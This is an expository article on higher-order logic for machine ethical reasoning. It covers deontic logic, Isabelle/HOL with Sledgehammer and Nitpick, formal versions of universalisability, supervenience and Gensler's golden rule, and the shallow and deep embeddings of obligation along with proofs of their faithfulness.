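# Higher-order logic for machine ethical reasoning

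## Machine ethics, the logic of obligation and higher-order logic

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a formal language for making claims about individuals and about their properties and relations. Its main users are mathematicians, who check proofs in it, and engineers, who use it to verify hardware and software. Over roughly the past decade, a group of logicians and computer scientists has also used it to reason about moral and legal norms. They write norms as formulas, and a program derives their consequences or finds conflicts between them. This work belongs to machine ethics, a field whose researchers try to build machines that behave in morally acceptable ways, including machines that use reasoning to work out what is acceptable. It also draws on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

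### What machine ethics tries to build

Researchers often divide the field using the four kinds of agent that the philosopher James Moor describes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An ethical impact agent helps or harms people through its actions, whether or not anyone meant it to. A digital watch counts if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has a safeguard built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something).

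Moor thought the explicit agent was the right target. Full ethical agents may never exist as machines, and implicit ones seemed to him too modest an aim. He described the explicit agent as acting *from* ethical principles, while lesser machines only act *according to* them. A cash machine deals honestly with its customers, but it contains no principle of honest dealing that it could apply to a new case. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may in some cases be one of degree. Whether an explicit agent would also be competent at ethics is disputed.

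Moor left open how a machine would acquire its ethical knowledge. Programmers might write it in, or a neural network might learn it in training. Researchers who use HOL take the first route, usually with a design like the one in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019). Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre place a separate ethical reasoner on top of whatever system chooses the actions. That system, the planner, proposes an action. The ethical reasoner receives the proposal, pointers to the relevant facts and formally stated norms. Before the machine acts, the reasoner returns a verdict on whether the action is acceptable, together with an explanation.

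Suppose the software that runs a smart home proposes to keep a recording of a visitor who never consented. Given these facts and the applicable rules of data protection law, the reasoner would reject the action and cite the rule. The design is attractive because the reasoner checks the proposed action rather than the computation behind it, so the planner can be a neural network or a hand-written program. Its weak point is the input, because the reasoner can derive a bad verdict without any logical error if the facts are wrong or the norms leave out something that matters.

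### From propositional to higher-order logic

The norms have to be in some formal language, and the languages differ in what they can express. The simplest is propositional logic, which treats whole sentences as units and joins them with "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". In it, "If Anna lied, Anna did wrong" becomes

L → W

where L stands for "Anna lied" and W for "Anna did wrong". Nothing follows about Ben. He needs a formula of his own, and so does everyone else.

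First-order logic looks inside the sentence. It has names for individuals, symbols for their properties and relations, and variables that range over individuals, with ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "some". "Whoever lies does wrong" becomes

∀x (Lies x → DoesWrong x)

From this and "Anna lies" a program can derive that Anna does wrong, and the same formula serves for Ben.

Now take "Anna has every virtue". This sentence generalises over virtues, and virtues are properties of people. Higher-order logic allows a variable to range over properties directly:

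∀p (Virtue p → p anna)

Suppose that for every property p, if p is a virtue, then Anna has p. If honesty is a virtue, it follows that Anna is honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006) has a similar example, "Napoleon has all the properties of a great general", which it analyses as "for every property p, if all great generals have p, then Napoleon has p". Both statements cover all the relevant properties without listing them.

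Without some restriction, this freedom leads to paradox. If properties could apply to themselves, one could define the property of *not applying to itself*, and that property would apply to itself exactly when it did not. Alonzo Church, whose 1940 system is the version of HOL used here, avoided the paradox by giving every expression a type. Individuals have type i, and truth values (true and false) have type o. For any two types α and β, there is also a type α → β of functions that take something of type α and return something of type β. A property of individuals is then a function that takes an individual and returns true or false.

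| Expression | Type | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| anna | i | an individual |
| Lies anna | o | a sentence, true or false |
| Honest | i → o | a property of individuals |
| Trusts | i → i → o | a relation between two individuals |
| Virtue | (i → o) → o | a property of properties |

The relation in the fourth row takes its arguments one at a time. "Trusts anna" is the property of being someone Anna trusts, and applying it to an individual gives a sentence. "Honest Honest" is not an expression of the language, since Honest applies only to individuals. The paradoxical property cannot be expressed for the same reason.

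Church also needed a way to refer to functions that have no name, and for this he used the Greek letter λ (lambda). The term λn. 4·n + 3 denotes the function that takes a number n and returns 4·n + 3, so applying it to 5 gives 23. In the same way λx. ¬(Lies x), with ¬ for "not", denotes the property of not lying. Applied to Anna, it gives the sentence ¬(Lies anna). One can also make it the subject of a further claim:

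Virtue (λx. ¬(Lies x))

If not lying is a virtue and Anna has every virtue, then Anna does not lie. This follows even if the language has no word for the property of not lying. Even the quantifier ∀ is an abbreviation for a function, one that takes a property and returns true when everything of the relevant type has that property. A λ-term can similarly define obligation as a function.

The drawback of this expressive power is that HOL is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every formula, whether it is valid. First-order logic is also undecidable, and both contain simpler fragments that are decidable. Benzmüller and colleagues reply to sceptics that undecidability was often not an obstacle in their case studies. This is reasonable evidence for examples of the size they tried, but it does not guarantee the same result for the next example.

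### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Nothing in the formulas so far separates what people do from what they ought to do. Deontic logic makes this distinction. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, trace it as an academic discipline to a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. Its basic symbol is O, where Op means "it is obligatory that p" or "it ought to be that p". The other two notions follow by definition:

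- Pp, "it is permitted that p", means ¬O¬p: there is no obligation that p be false.
- Fp, "it is forbidden that p", means O¬p: there is an obligation that p be false.

The pattern resembles the older logic of necessity and possibility, in which something is possible when its negation is not necessary. The two logics differ because whatever is necessary is true, but people break their obligations, so a usable deontic logic must not allow the step from Op to p.

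Logicians define O using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could be, in which each proposition is either true or false. Relative to any given world, some worlds are acceptable, those in which everything obligatory at the given world holds. Op is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, Pp when p holds in at least one, and Fp when p holds in none.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), used there for another purpose, illustrates this. Anna has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon. The car is back by noon in every acceptable world, but Anna buys the friend dinner in only some of them. So returning the car on time is obligatory, failing to return it on time is forbidden, and buying dinner is permitted but not obligatory. If Anna forgets to return the car, the actual world is not one of the acceptable ones,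 but the obligation still stands.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the system that goes with this picture. Besides ordinary propositional logic it has two axioms, known as K and D:

K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

By K, if an obligatory "if … then" statement has an obligatory antecedent, its consequent is obligatory too. For example, if it ought to be that Anna apologises if she is late, and it ought to be that she is late, then it ought to be that she apologises. The mere fact that she is late is not enough. D rules out conflicts, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. If Op and O¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in every acceptable world. That is impossible, so there could be no acceptable worlds. SDL excludes this case by requiring that from every world at least one world is acceptable, a condition called seriality. Without it, everything would be obligatory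 in a world with no acceptable alternatives.

SDL also has a rule, necessitation, that makes every theorem obligatory. "If Anna posts the letter, she posts it or burns it" is a logical truth, so by necessitation it is obligatory. By K, if Anna ought to post the letter, she ought to post it or burn it. That sounds wrong, since burning the letter would satisfy the derived obligation. D is just as open to dispute, because people do seem to face conflicting obligations, as when someone makes two promises and can keep only one. SDL cannot describe such a person without contradiction. It remains the benchmark because it is simple and most rival systems are easiest to understand as repairs to it.

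### What the software takes in and returns

Most experiments with norms in HOL run in Isabelle, a proof assistant. The user gives it definitions, assumptions, a claim and a proof, and it checks each step of the proof. It returns either a theorem or an error at the step that fails. The user writes proofs in a structured language meant to be readable by both people and the machine. Isabelle/HOL is the version for higher-order logic.

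Writing every proof step by hand is slow, so Isabelle/HOL includes a proof search tool, Sledgehammer. It takes the claim the user is trying to prove, adds hundreds of definitions and earlier theorems that look relevant, and sends the problem to several independent theorem provers in parallel. The tool's manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), gives a default time limit of 30 seconds. If a prover succeeds, the user typically gets back one line of proof text to insert. Paulson acknowledges in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that the translation into the provers' own languages is not always sound. This does little harm, because the result comes back as an Isabelle proof, which Isabelle checks before accepting.

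Nitpick, by contrast, is a model finder that searches for a situation in which a claim is false. *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025) illustrates how the two tools work together, using the claim that if a set A has a member, then "the member of A" belongs to A. Nitpick tries domains of one, two and then three individuals, and finds a counterexample at three. In it, A has two members, so "the member of A" does not pick out a unique individual and can denote the third individual, which is outside A. When Blanchette adds the condition that A has exactly one member, Nitpick finds no counterexample in domains of up to 50 individuals, and Sledgehammer returns a proof.

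That last step was necessary because failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Nitpick builds only finite models and, as Blanchette and Nipkow explain in *Nitpick*, approximates infinite collections by finite parts of them. The manual gives an example in which Nitpick finds no counterexample to the plainly false claim that every property holds of the function "add one".

These tools address three questions about a set of norms, which *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre) lists as consistency, entailment and compliance.

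- **Consistency:** can all the norms hold together? The user asks Nitpick to refute the claim "False", which it can do only by finding a model of the assumptions. A genuine model settles the matter. If none turns up, the norms may be inconsistent, and a proof of "False" from them would confirm it.
- **Entailment:** does a particular obligation follow from the norms? Sledgehammer looks for a proof that it does, and Nitpick for a situation in which the norms hold and the obligation does not.
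- **Compliance:** does the present situation satisfy the norms? Here the user adds the facts of the case and asks whether they breach any obligation.

Consistency usually comes first because, in classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. A machine with inconsistent norms could give a correct proof of any obligation.

In the same paper, Benzmüller and colleagues tested the tools on a small case from European data protection law. Its norms require that a company process personal data lawfully, that it erase the data if the processing was unlawful, and that it keep the data if the processing was lawful. In this case the processing was unlawful, so the company has already breached the first norm. Two of the provers behind Sledgehammer took a few milliseconds to prove that the company must now erase the data. On two further queries, where the right answer was no, the provers found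 no proof and Nitpick found countermodels. The norms were encoded in input/output logic rather than SDL. Input/output logic treats norms as rules that yield obligations when given facts, and the encoding only approximated it. The case has only three norms and one fact, so the speed is little evidence of how the tools would perform on a whole statute.

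## Moral principles that speak of all properties

Each of the data protection norms concerns one kind of act, such as keeping or erasing a file. Some moral principles are more general. "Treat like cases alike" applies to acts of every kind, and it leaves open which similarities matter. Writing it as a formula requires a variable that ranges over properties, as does writing "Anna has every virtue".

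### Acts alike in every relevant respect

Philosophers call this principle universalisability. If it is wrong for Anna to read Ben's letters, it is also wrong for anyone else in the same situation. With ↔ for "if and only if", the principle is

∀a∀b((∀P(Relevant P → (P a ↔ P b))) → (Right a ↔ Right b))

Here a and b are acts, which the logic treats as individuals, and P is a property of acts. If a and b have the same relevant properties, then either both are right or neither is.

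Someone with a fixed list of relevant properties could do without the variable P. If only harm and consent mattered, the principle would be

∀a∀b(((Harmful a ↔ Harmful b) ∧ (Consensual a ↔ Consensual b)) → (Right a ↔ Right b))

This is first-order, but it commits its user to a particular view of what matters. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on well-being, would write a different list from a Kantian, who looks at the principle behind the act. Both can accept the version with P. That version also implies, whatever is on the list, that if Anna's act is right and Ben's is not, one act has a relevant property that the other lacks.

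Without the condition "Relevant P", the principle is trivial. It would apply only to acts that share every property, and one property of a is being identical to a, or λx. x = a. If b has all of a's properties, it has this one, so b is a. The principle then reduces to the claim that an act has the same moral status as itself. Substituting Right for P gives a shorter proof, since acts that share every property share rightness. Church's logic defines identity as the sharing of all properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

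The principle therefore needs "Relevant", which is a predicate of properties and, like Virtue, has type (i → o) → o. This takes the principle beyond second-order logic, the part of HOL whose variables range over individuals and over their properties and relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) sets out a version of second-order logic in which predicates apply only to individuals, so "Relevant P" is not a formula there.

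The formula does not specify which properties are relevant. If no property were relevant, any two acts would count as alike, and either all acts would be right or none would. To apply the principle to two real cases, a program has to prove that they agree in *every* relevant property, so the user has to supply a list and state that it is complete. With that list, the formula reduces to a first-order one like the example about harm and consent. The higher-order version is more useful for arguments about the list itself, or for arguments that should hold for any list.

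Rabinowicz (1979), in *The Universalizability Dilemma*, quotes a textbook complaint that a rule about exactly similar cases seems useless, because no two people are ever in exactly the same circumstances, while a rule about relevantly similar cases gives no clear guidance until someone settles what is relevant. A review of his book *Universalizability* adds another difficulty with exact similarity. If Leibniz was right that no two distinct things have exactly the same qualities, excluding the property "being identical to a" does not help, because only a has all of a's qualities.

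Rabinowicz's own formula compares possible worlds. Suppose that in one world Anna has borrowed Ben's car, and that a second world differs only in that Anna and Ben have changed places. If a world where Anna returns the car is acceptable relative to the first, then a world where Ben returns it must be acceptable relative to the second. In general, every world acceptable relative to the first must have a counterpart acceptable relative to the second. This captures the idea, central to *Universalizability* (1979), that duties do not depend on who the individuals are. On Leibniz's view, though, the two worlds would be the same world, so the condition would hold automatically.

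Philosophers have also disagreed about whether universalisability belongs to logic or to morality. According to *Impartiality and Consistency* (1961), many held at the time that it was a purely formal feature of moral terms, so that asserting it meant taking no moral position. R. M. Hare was among them. HOL does not include the principle, so a model in which two acts agree in every relevant property but only one is right breaks no law of the logic. Anyone who wants a machine to respect universalisability has to add it as an axiom.

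### No moral difference without a natural difference

Moral supervenience has almost the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. Keep fixed the sum, the method, the client's trust and all the consequences. It then seems impossible for a second act to match this one in every such way and yet be right. The general claim is that there can be no moral difference without a natural difference:

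∀a∀b((∀P(Natural P → (P a ↔ P b))) → ∀M(Moral M → (M a ↔ M b)))

This formula has two predicates of properties, Natural and Moral. If every relevant property is natural, universalisability implies the part of supervenience that concerns rightness, because acts that agree in all natural properties then agree in all relevant ones and so have the same status. The converse fails because supervenience allows any natural property to make a moral difference, even the eye colour of the person acting.

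If Natural covered all properties, the claim would again be trivial, since a moral difference is itself a difference. But narrower choices also have problems. Philosophers define "natural" in very different ways, and on many definitions two situations could be naturally alike but differ morally because of what supernatural beings do in them. Replacing "natural" with "non-moral" creates a problem for anyone who thinks that goodness is pleasantness, because they count pleasantness as a moral property, and two worlds might differ only in pleasantness.

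As written, the formula compares acts only within a single world, so it expresses what philosophers call weak supervenience. It allows rightness to go with the greatest happiness in one world and with virtue in another. Strong supervenience also compares acts across worlds. HOL can express this by making each property depend on a world as well as an act. The formula then compares P a w with P b v, and M a w with M b v, for all worlds w and v.

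### Gensler's formal ethics

Gensler worked with formulas of this kind well before the recent HOL experiments. Gensler, in *Formal Ethics*, studies moral principles through their form, above all the golden rule, "Treat others as you want to be treated". His textbook *Introduction to Logic* (Gensler, 2017) contains a symbolic proof of a version of that rule. It relies on universalisability, which he considers one of the few principles that almost all moral philosophers accept. In the notation used here, with ■ for "in every actual or hypothetical case", his formula is

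Permissible a → ∃F(F a ∧ ■∀x(F x → Permissible x))

If an act is permissible, it has some property F such that any act with F would be permissible too. Gensler restricts F to *universal* properties instead of using a predicate like Relevant. A universal property is one that can be described without evaluative words, proper names or pointer words such as "I" and "this". "Stealing a new computer from one's neighbour" qualifies, but "stealing Pat's computer" does not because it contains a proper name. "An act whose agent has blue eyes" also qualifies, because a universal property need not be morally important.

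His golden rule forbids the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling that the same be done to oneself in the same situation. Suppose Anna steals Ben's bicycle and does not consent to his stealing hers if their situations were reversed. The 35-line proof derives a contradiction roughly as follows.

1. By acting, Anna commits herself to the view that her act is permissible.
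2. By universalisability, her act has a universal property G that makes any act permissible.
3. Her act also has a complete description H, which includes all its universal properties and therefore G.
4. In the reversed case Ben's act fits H, so it has G and is permissible.
5. Accepting that his act is permissible commits Anna to consenting to it, and she does not.

The definition of a complete description in step 3 also quantifies over properties. An axiom guarantees that every act has a complete description, even if it is too long to write down. Steps 1 and 5 assume that people ought to be conscientious, meaning their actions and consent should match their moral beliefs. Someone who rejects that ideal can reject the conclusion.

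The rule also permits some harmful acts. Gensler describes Electra, who mistakenly believes that electric shocks are pleasant. She is willing to receive them, so she can give them to others without breaking the rule. He proposes combining the rule with knowledge, imagination and criticism of one's own desires. A machine that used the rule would need these too, and the logic cannot provide them. Gensler also proves a broader rule that resembles Kant's principle of universal law.

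### Chains of "better than"

Moral arguments also generalise over things other than properties of acts. Alan Gewirth's argument for rights, for example, quantifies over an agent's purposes. Arguments about comparative value often need relations. Suppose that option A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Many philosophers regard such a cycle as irrational, and it can have any number of steps. To rule out all cycles at once, one needs the *transitive closure* of "better than", the relation that holds between x and y when some finite chain of "better than" steps leads from x to y. HOL defines it by quantifying over relations:

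Better* x y means ∀R((∀u∀v(Better u v → R u v) ∧ ∀u∀v∀w((R u v ∧ R v w) → R u w)) → R x y)

Better* x y means that x stands to y in every transitive relation that includes "better than". If a finite chain of "better than" steps leads from x to y, every such relation holds between them. Conversely, being connected by a finite chain is itself a transitive relation that includes "better than", so if every such relation holds between x and y, a chain connects them. The ban on cycles is then one short formula, ∀x ¬(Better* x x).

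*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) uses transitive closure to state conditions weaker than transitivity. Acyclicity forbids cycles in which every step is strictly better. Suzumura consistency also forbids cycles that mix strictly better steps with "at least as good as" steps. For example, acyclicity allows a ranking in which A and B are equally good, B and C are equally good, and C is strictly better than A, but Suzumura consistency does not.

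First-order logic can forbid cycles of two steps with one formula, cycles of three steps with another, and so on, but it cannot define the closure. The reason is the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a set of first-order sentences has a model, the whole set has one. Suppose a first-order formula C(x, y) did mean "a finite chain leads from x to y". Take two names, c and d, and consider these sentences together:

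- C(c, d)
- no chain of one step leads from c to d
- no chain of two steps leads from c to d, and so on for every number of steps.

Every finite subset of this list has a model, because one can connect c and d by a chain longer than any the subset forbids. By compactness, the whole list has a model. In that model, C(c, d) is true but no finite chain connects c and d, so C does not mean "connected by a finite chain".

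### What "all properties" means

The HOL definition escapes this argument only if "every relation" means every relation whatsoever. On this reading, called standard semantics, every collection of acts counts as a property of acts, even if no one could describe it. Three acts therefore have eight properties, and infinitely many acts have a larger infinity of properties.

A serious drawback of standard semantics is that no proof system can prove all the formulas valid under it. A few second-order axioms describe the natural numbers so exactly that every arithmetical truth follows from them. A program with a complete proof system could therefore prove every truth of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel showed no program can do.

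In 1950 Leon Henkin introduced a semantics for which HOL has a complete proof system. In a Henkin model the quantifiers range over a chosen collection of properties and relations, which must include every one that a formula can define. A formula is provable exactly when it is true in all Henkin models. But HOL then behaves like a first-order theory in which individuals and properties are different sorts of object and a further relation connects each individual to the properties it has. Compactness also returns, so in some Henkin models Better* holds between two options that no finite chain connects, because the model's collection of relations leaves out "connected by a finite chain".

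The choice between the standard and Henkin readings matters less for moral arguments than it might seem. Standard models are also Henkin models, so anything proved from the axioms is true on either reading. The proof that unrestricted universalisability is trivial uses only the property λx. x = a, which a formula defines. When there are finitely many individuals, the two readings coincide, since a formula can list the members of any collection.

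### Quine's objection

The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". He objected that quantifying over properties assumes that sets exist, which is a substantial claim about the world and not part of logic. Under standard semantics, one second-order sentence with purely logical vocabulary has a model exactly if the continuum hypothesis is true. This hypothesis concerns the possible sizes of infinite sets, and the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. The example supports Quine's objection because it shows that a supposedly logical question can depend on an unsettled question about sets.

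George Boolos replied that the disputed quantifiers can be read as ordinary plurals, so that "there is a property" means roughly "there are some things". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plural Quantification* (2004) discusses the sentence "Some critics admire only one another", which people understand without any theory of sets, although it has no first-order paraphrase in its own vocabulary. Boolos's reading suits properties of individuals better than it suits moral principles in general. It gives no natural reading of quantifiers over relations, which the definition of Better* needs, and philosophers dispute whether plurals extend to higher levels. It also has trouble with possibility, because a deceptive act might have been honest, whereas one of *these* acts could not have failed to be one of them.

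Henkin proposed a different reply, a nominalistic reading of higher-order logic, which Fernandes (2022) develops in detail in *Henkin on Nominalism and Higher-Order Logic*. A nominalist denies that there are abstract objects such as sets. A more modest answer is enough for someone who only wants to check a moral argument. Quine's objection concerns what the premises commit a person to and whether they count as logic, and it gives no reason to doubt that the conclusion follows from them.

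### Undecidability in practice

Henkin's result does not make HOL decidable. If a formula is a theorem, a systematic search will eventually find a proof, but if it is not, the search may never end. Benzmüller and colleagues answer that many problems about norms remain decidable after translation into HOL. Their example is the claim that two propositions, φ and ψ, both hold at every world accessible from any given one. In HOL it becomes

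∀w∀v(¬(R w v) ∨ (φ v ∧ ψ v))

where R w v means that v is accessible from w, and ∨ means "or". This formula belongs to the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic in which a program can always determine validity. The HOL provers pass such problems to specialised solvers.

The reply is convincing for simple norms about acceptable worlds, but less so for principles like universalisability. Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that second-order logic is decidable if its formulas are only about properties of individuals, not relations. But the logic is no longer decidable once quantifiers also range over properties of properties, and Relevant is a property of properties. A user can often restore decidability by replacing Relevant with a finite list, but this gives up the generality that made HOL attractive.

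### When two reasons become one

HOL is also *extensional*, meaning that two functions are identical if they return the same values for the same arguments, however people describe them. Suppose that Anna happens to be the only left-handed person. If properties are functions from acts to truth values, "done by Anna" and "done by a left-handed person" are the same property. Gensler's ban on proper names would exclude the first description and admit the second, but no HOL predicate can hold of one and not the other. Adding possible worlds solves this case, because someone else could have been left-handed.

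Higher-order logic still has trouble distinguishing reasons when it treats a proposition as a function from worlds to truth values, because propositions true in the same worlds are then identical. This is often acceptable for obligations. Under an axiom of the logic that Parent and Benzmüller encode, if two conditions are necessarily equivalent, whatever is obligatory given one is obligatory given the other. But reasons require finer distinctions. "Ben is in pain" and "Ben is in pain and 17 is prime" are true in the same worlds, yet the fact about 17 seems to be no part of the reason to help him. The problem is worse if basic moral principles hold in every possible world, because "cruelty is wrong" and "promises bind" are then the same proposition, which is also the proposition that 17 is prime. A machine using this encoding could not represent the difference between acting on one principle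 and acting on the other.

The problem also affects supervenience. Suppose that an act is right in any world if and only if it maximises happiness there. Rightness and maximising happiness are then the same function, so if maximising happiness is natural, rightness is too. It follows immediately that rightness supervenes on the natural, but this doesn't establish whether happiness *makes* acts right.

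Some logicians have built higher-order systems without extensionality, in which equivalent propositions can remain distinct. Within ordinary HOL, a user can introduce reasons as a separate type and add a function that assigns a proposition to each. "Ben is in pain" and its arithmetical variant can then be two reasons with the same proposition. The user must then write axioms for how reasons combine and when a reason supports an act, because these no longer follow from the logic itself.

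## Obligation defined inside higher-order logic

Because HOL is extensional, obligation cannot simply be a function from truth values to truth values. Suppose that Anna returned the borrowed car and that it rained. Both sentences are true, so a function O would have to return the same result for both. If Anna ought to have returned the car, then it also ought to have rained. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, lead their students into the same problem with "knows" in place of "ought". From the assumption that Carla knows one truth, Isabelle proves that she knows every truth.

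The solution is to let a sentence be true in some possible worlds and false in others, and to define O by what holds in the acceptable worlds. A *shallow embedding* does this by defining the operators of another logic (the object logic) directly as HOL functions on worlds. Unmodified HOL provers can then reason in the object logic.

### From truth values to worlds

The embedding adds a basic type μ, for possible worlds, to the types i and o. A proposition is a function of type μ → o, which takes a world and returns true or false. For example, "It rains" returns true at worlds where it rains. Properties of individuals also take a world, so Lies has type i → μ → o, and "Lies anna w" means that Anna lies in world w. The embedding also includes a relation R between worlds, where R w v means that v is acceptable relative to w.

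HOL's own connectives join truth values, so they cannot join propositions of this new kind. Each therefore gets a lifted counterpart, with its own symbol:

| Deontic logic | Definition in HOL | Meaning at world w |
|---|---|---|
| ~φ | λw. ¬(φ w) | φ is false at w |
| φ & ψ | λw. (φ w ∧ ψ w) | both are true at w |
| φ ⊃ ψ | λw. (φ w → ψ w) | if φ is true at w, so is ψ |
| All x. φ x | λw. ∀x (φ x w) | every individual has φ at w |
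| Oφ | λw. ∀v (R w v → φ v) | φ is true at every acceptable world |
| Pφ | λw. ∃v (R w v ∧ φ v) | φ is true at some acceptable world |

Only O and P involve worlds other than w. "Anna returned the car" and "it rained" are now different functions, because in some worlds she returns it on a dry day. One can therefore be obligatory without the other.

These definitions already yield all of SDL except axiom D. For K, suppose that O(φ ⊃ ψ) and Oφ are true at w, and take any acceptable world v. Both φ ⊃ ψ and φ are true at v, so ψ is too. Necessitation holds because whatever is true at every world is true at the acceptable ones.

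### Unfolding a norm

Take the norm "It ought to be that whoever has made a promise keeps it":

O(All x. (Promised x ⊃ Keeps x))

Replacing each operator by its definition, from the inside out, gives:

1. O(All x. (λw. (Promised x w → Keeps x w)))
2. O(λw. ∀x (Promised x w → Keeps x w))
3. λw. ∀v (R w v → (λw. ∀x (Promised x w → Keeps x w)) v)
4. λw. ∀v (R w v → ∀x (Promised x v → Keeps x v))

The last step applies the inner function to v, which leaves only HOL. Isabelle performs these replacements in the background, so the user can read and write the original formula. Applying the function in line 4 to a particular world gives a first-order formula, which the fast first-order provers that Sledgehammer calls can handle.

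Unfolding also exposes ambiguities. The English norm could equally mean All x. (Promised x ⊃ O(Keeps x)), which unfolds to

λw. ∀x (Promised x w → ∀v (R w v → Keeps x v))

In this second version, Promised applies to w, the world where people make the promises, while in line 4 it applies to v. If Anna has made a promise, it follows from the second version that she ought to keep it, but not from the first, because she may never have promised anything in the acceptable worlds.

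Another choice is whom "everyone" includes. In the table, x ranges over the same individuals at every world. "Everyone ought to be vaccinated" is then equivalent to "it ought to be that everyone is vaccinated", because the order of the quantifiers over people and worlds does not matter. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) proves both directions, known as the Barcan formula and its converse, in Isabelle. The equivalence fails if x ranges only over those who exist at the world in question, since an acceptable world may contain a child who does not exist in ours. To use this reading, a user adds a predicate for existing at a world and changes one definition.

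### Truth at the actual world and at every world

An unfolded norm is true or false only relative to a world, so the user also has to decide at which worlds to assert it. Benzmüller and colleagues distinguish two options. A proposition φ is *globally valid* if it is true at every world, ∀w φ w, and *locally valid* if it is true at the actual world, φ a, where a names that world.

Confusing the two can produce a contradiction. Suppose a company has processed some data unlawfully and a user enters this fact globally. The processing is then unlawful in every world, including the acceptable ones, so by the definition of O it ought to be unlawful. Given the norm that it ought to be lawful, this violates axiom D. If the user enters the fact locally, it has no consequences for the acceptable worlds and the contradiction does not arise. A user can assert norms globally if they are meant to hold in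 all circumstances, but should assert the facts of a case only at world a.

### Where axiom D comes from

Axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations, does not follow from the definitions alone. At a world w it unfolds to

¬(∀v (R w v → φ v) ∧ ∀v (R w v → ¬(φ v)))

SDL gets it from seriality, the requirement that every world has an acceptable alternative v, where φ cannot be both true and false. Without such a v, both halves are true and D fails. HOL can express this correspondence as a single theorem, since φ is a variable over functions:

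∀φ∀w ((~(Oφ & O~φ)) w) ↔ ∀w∃v R w v

Other conditions on R correspond to other principles. If every world is acceptable relative to itself, Oφ ⊃ φ is valid, which means that every obligation is fulfilled. SDL omits this condition, so Nitpick finds a countermodel to the principle. In an earlier project, Benzmüller and two co-workers used the same technique to verify 15 modal logics and the 25 inclusions among them.

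### Shallow and deep embeddings

A shallow embedding does not preserve how a formula is written, so Op and O~~p are the same function and cannot be distinguished in HOL. A *deep embedding* represents formulas as data. The user declares a type whose members are atoms and the formulas built from them, such as Neg F, Imp F G and Ob F for any formulas F and G. A separate evaluation function, defined by recursion on the structure of a formula, gives the formula's truth value at a world in a model. Its clause for obligation makes Ob F true at w when F is true at every world acceptable from w.

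Representing formulas as data makes it possible to state claims about them, such as that a given proof system derives every valid formula. It also keeps "cruelty is wrong" and "promises bind" distinct as formulas, even if they are true in exactly the same worlds. This only partly solves the problem of distinguishing moral reasons, because the evaluation function still gives both formulas the same truth value in every world, so Ob cannot distinguish them.

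Benzmüller (2025), in *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL*, compared the two styles on basic modal logic, which has the same definitions with "necessary" in place of "obligatory". He tested two shallow versions. In the minimal version, which resembles the table above, a formula depends only on a world. In the maximal version, every formula also takes the set of worlds, the relation R and the truth values of the atoms as explicit arguments.

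| Embedding | Valid statements proved with Sledgehammer | Invalid statements refuted by Nitpick |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal shallow | 36 of 38 | 5 of 5 |
| Maximal shallow | 34 of 38 | 4 of 5 |
| Deep | 33 of 38 | 5 of 5 |

The minimal version did best, probably because its formulas are much shorter once unfolded. But the gap is three statements out of 38, none of them about norms, so it is weak evidence about larger moral theories.

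### Faithfulness

An error in one definition can make the provers reason correctly in the wrong logic. If someone defined Oφ as λw. ∀v (R w v ∧ φ v), with "and" in place of "if … then", nothing would be obligatory unless every world were acceptable. An embedding is *faithful* if a formula is valid in the object logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. The provers then derive only obligations that the object logic supports, and every such obligation is a theorem of HOL.

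In the early work, logicians proved faithfulness by hand for one logic at a time. The usual proof turns each possible-worlds model into a model of HOL and back, then shows by induction that every formula has the same truth value in both. Atoms agree by construction, and if φ agrees at every world, then so do ~φ and Oφ, since their values depend only on those of φ. Benzmüller and colleagues warn that such a proof does not guarantee that the Isabelle file is free of bugs.

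Isabelle cannot carry out this induction on shallow formulas, because they are functions with no recorded structure. In 2025 Benzmüller solved the problem by putting deep and shallow embeddings side by side. Isabelle does the induction on the deep formulas and, given a one-line instruction, proves that each has the same truth value as its shallow counterpart. This holds in every model, including the serial ones, so the result covers propositional SDL.

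Quantifiers make the proof much harder. A translation must sometimes rename the named variables in a deep formula to avoid binding the wrong one. Another difficulty is that the variables are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, so they can pick out only countably many individuals, while a model may contain uncountably many. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore used Isabelle to prove a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, by which every such model has a countable part where the same formulas are true. They could then show that a formula is valid in the deep embedding exactly when it is valid in every interpretation of the minimal shallow one. Their logic has only two-place relations and the same individuals in every world. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) extends machine-checked faithfulness to a logic that also quantifies over sets of individuals.

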